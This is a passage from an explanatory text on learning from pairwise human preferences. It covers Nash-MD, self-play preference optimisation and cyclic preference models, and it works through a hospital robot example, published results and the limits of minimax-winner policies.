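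Munos and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from the starting model μ. Against a fixed opponent, the problem is then the same as the penalised objective behind direct preference optimization, with a response's win rate in place of its reward. At the equilibrium, the opponent is the policy itself, so

$$\pi(y)\propto\mu(y)\,e^{P(y\succ\pi)/\tau}$$

Here τ is the strength of the penalty and P(y ≻ π) is the rate at which response *y* beats the policy's own responses. Munos and colleagues prove that with this penalty there is exactly one equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it as a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which players favour better options but still sometimes choose worse ones. The penalty also changes the equilibrium policy. For the lobby, with τ = 0.1 and a starting policy that uses the crossings equally often, the probabilities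 of A, B and C are about 0.20, 0.37 and 0.44. The robot now uses C most, and C beats this policy slightly more than half the time.

Their algorithm, Nash-MD, repeats two steps:

1. It blends the current policy with the starting model by multiplying powers of their probabilities, and uses the blend as the opponent.
2. It starts from the blend and makes each response more probable the more often it beats the opponent.

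After T rounds of Nash-MD, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). With τ = 0.1, this bound falls to 0.01 after about 80,000 rounds. The latest policy approaches the equilibrium, whereas in many older methods only the average of all past policies does, so a developer would have to store them all.

Munos and colleagues tested a version for neural networks on summarising online posts. A large language model, PaLM 2, made the final comparison instead of people. The table shows how often it preferred their policy's summaries to those of a policy trained by RLHF.

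| Opponent during training | Preferred to RLHF |
|---|---|
| Current policy | 48.9% |
| Blend with a weight of 1/8 on the starting model | 59.8% |
| Blend with a weight of 1/4 | 51.9% |
| Blend with a weight of 3/8 | 56.1% |
| Blend with a weight of 3/4 | 28.4% |
| Starting model | 14.8% |

A policy that learned to beat only the starting model did very badly, but the gains from the best blends were modest. The results fell and then rose again between weights of 1/8 and 3/8, which suggests that differences of a few points may be noise. Munos and colleagues say the experiment does not show that one approach is better, partly because the reward model and the preference model may differ in quality.

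### Self-play with one policy

Swamy and colleagues showed that the learner can play against itself instead of a separate opponent. If A beats B 70 per cent of the time, B beats A 30 per cent of the time, so both players face the same problem. Two copies of a learning algorithm that start with the same policy make the same updates, so the designer can run just one. Their method, *self-play preference optimisation*, keeps the last 10 to 100 runs in a queue and gives each new run a reward equal to its average result against them.

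This reward changes as the robot learns. If all recent runs used C, a run using B wins 60 per cent of its comparisons and a run using A wins 20 per cent, so the robot shifts towards B. Once most recent runs use B, A becomes the best choice. The average of policies over training approaches the minimax winner, but the policy at any one moment may be far from it.

In simulations, three groups with consistent but conflicting rankings judged three options, and the method found the minimax winner almost exactly for a range of group sizes. A learner that fitted a reward usually ended up choosing a single option. Swamy and colleagues also built a circular preference for a simulated four-legged robot. It favoured moving away from the centre, but ranked each direction below those just ahead of it round the circle. No direction could stay best for long, and the robot swept out full circles over the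 course of training.

The method also worked when the preferences had no cycle. On standard control tasks with a true reward, it matched or beat the learner that fitted a reward. When the researchers reversed some of the answers at random, it did about as well as that learner on some tasks and noticeably worse on others, probably because a fitted reward averages out mistakes. A program supplied all the answers in these tests.

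### Scores that can go round

A preference model that reads two responses together has to evaluate every pair, which becomes slow when there are many responses. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, instead give each response its own list of numbers and calculate preferences from the lists. In the simplest case, each response has two numbers, *u* and *v*, and the log-odds of preferring *i* to *j* are

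$$s(i\succ j)=u_i v_j-v_i u_j$$

If every *v* equals 1, this is the difference between two scores, as in the Bradley–Terry rule. If both numbers vary, the model can represent a cycle. For the lobby crossings, let A be (1, 0), B be (0, 0.85) and C be (−0.48, −1.39). The log-odds are then 0.85 for A over B, 0.41 for B over C and 1.39 for C over A, which gives the observed rates of 70, 60 and 80 per cent. Plotted on a plane, the crossings lie around the origin, and each beats the next one anticlockwise. Zhang and colleagues prove that with enough numbers per response, this form can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences.

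They tested it on four sets of cyclic preferences built from a public dataset that rates responses on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Their model predicted every comparison correctly, while a Bradley–Terry model got between 50 and 63 per cent right. Any fixed ranking gets at least one preference in a circle of three wrong, so if the three kinds of comparison are equally common, no model that ranks responses by a single score can get more than 67 per cent right. The test shows that the model can learn cycles built into the data, but it doesn't measure how common cycles are in human feedback.

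On RewardBench, a test of how well models pick the better response, the new model raised the average score from 74.9 to 82.3 per cent with a small language model and from 90.6 to 91.9 per cent with a larger one. These gains may come from the new model's extra flexibility and have nothing to do with cycles.

Zhang and colleagues also used the new model to train chatbots. When GPT-4-Turbo judged the responses, these chatbots had higher win rates in all 12 comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model. But their responses were also longer, and after a correction for length, their win rates were lower in 10 of the 12.

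### What not losing leaves out

Like the methods that look for a target, these methods return a single policy, but its justification is different. The minimax winner for the lobby uses B most often. If it were a target under the probability model, the staff would prefer B to A, but they prefer A to B 70 per cent of the time. Its only justification is that no alternative would win more than half the comparisons against it.

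However, the minimax winner does not use each option in proportion to how many people prefer it. In the group of 100 staff described earlier, 20 rank A first, 30 rank B first and 40 rank C first. The minimax winner uses B half the time and C only a third, because its proportions depend on the margins between pairs of options, not on how many people rank each one first. With two options, if 51 per cent prefer one, it always uses that one and never the option preferred by the other 49 per cent. Swamy and colleagues criticise reward learning for leaving half of an evenly divided population dissatisfied, but the minimax winner leaves nearly half dissatisfied when the split is slightly uneven. It also doesn't depend on how much people care, so the chatbot that never mentions the grant for low-income students would still win.

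Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium is less sensitive to who answers than a policy that maximises the fitted reward. In their example, the preferences of three groups form a cycle. If one group shrinks from 33.3 to 32.3 per cent of the population, the equilibrium's probabilities for the three responses change from equal thirds to about 34, 34 and 32 per cent, while the reward-maximising policy switches to a single response. This stability depends on the cycle, because when two options are almost equally preferred, a small change in the population can switch the equilibrium completely too.

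The result also depends on the options available. If the robot could use only B and C, it would always use B. Adding A makes it use C a third of the time, although the comparison between B and C has not changed. People's choices can also be sensitive to the options available, since Butler and Pogrebna found systematic inconsistencies when they added or removed some.

Adding near-copies of an option changes the minimax winner less than it changes a ranking by average win rate. If the hospital films two more versions of B that look the same to the staff, the minimax winner divides B's half of the probability among the three versions. In the ranking by average win rate, A overtakes C because A is now compared with more options that it usually beats.

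Randomising may also be a mistake. A patient who meets the robot every day may care more about knowing what it will do than about which crossing it uses, and two people who ask a chatbot the same question may reasonably expect the same answer. The calculation assumes that a mixture is as good as its average result. The hospital could test that assumption by asking staff to compare a whole week of mixed crossings with a week of identical ones, as with the sets of biographies of women and men.

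The hospital could also draw a crossing once, using the minimax probabilities, and keep it. Before the draw, no alternative would be expected to win more than half the comparisons, and afterwards the robot would be predictable. But whichever crossing was drawn, most of the staff would prefer some other one every day.
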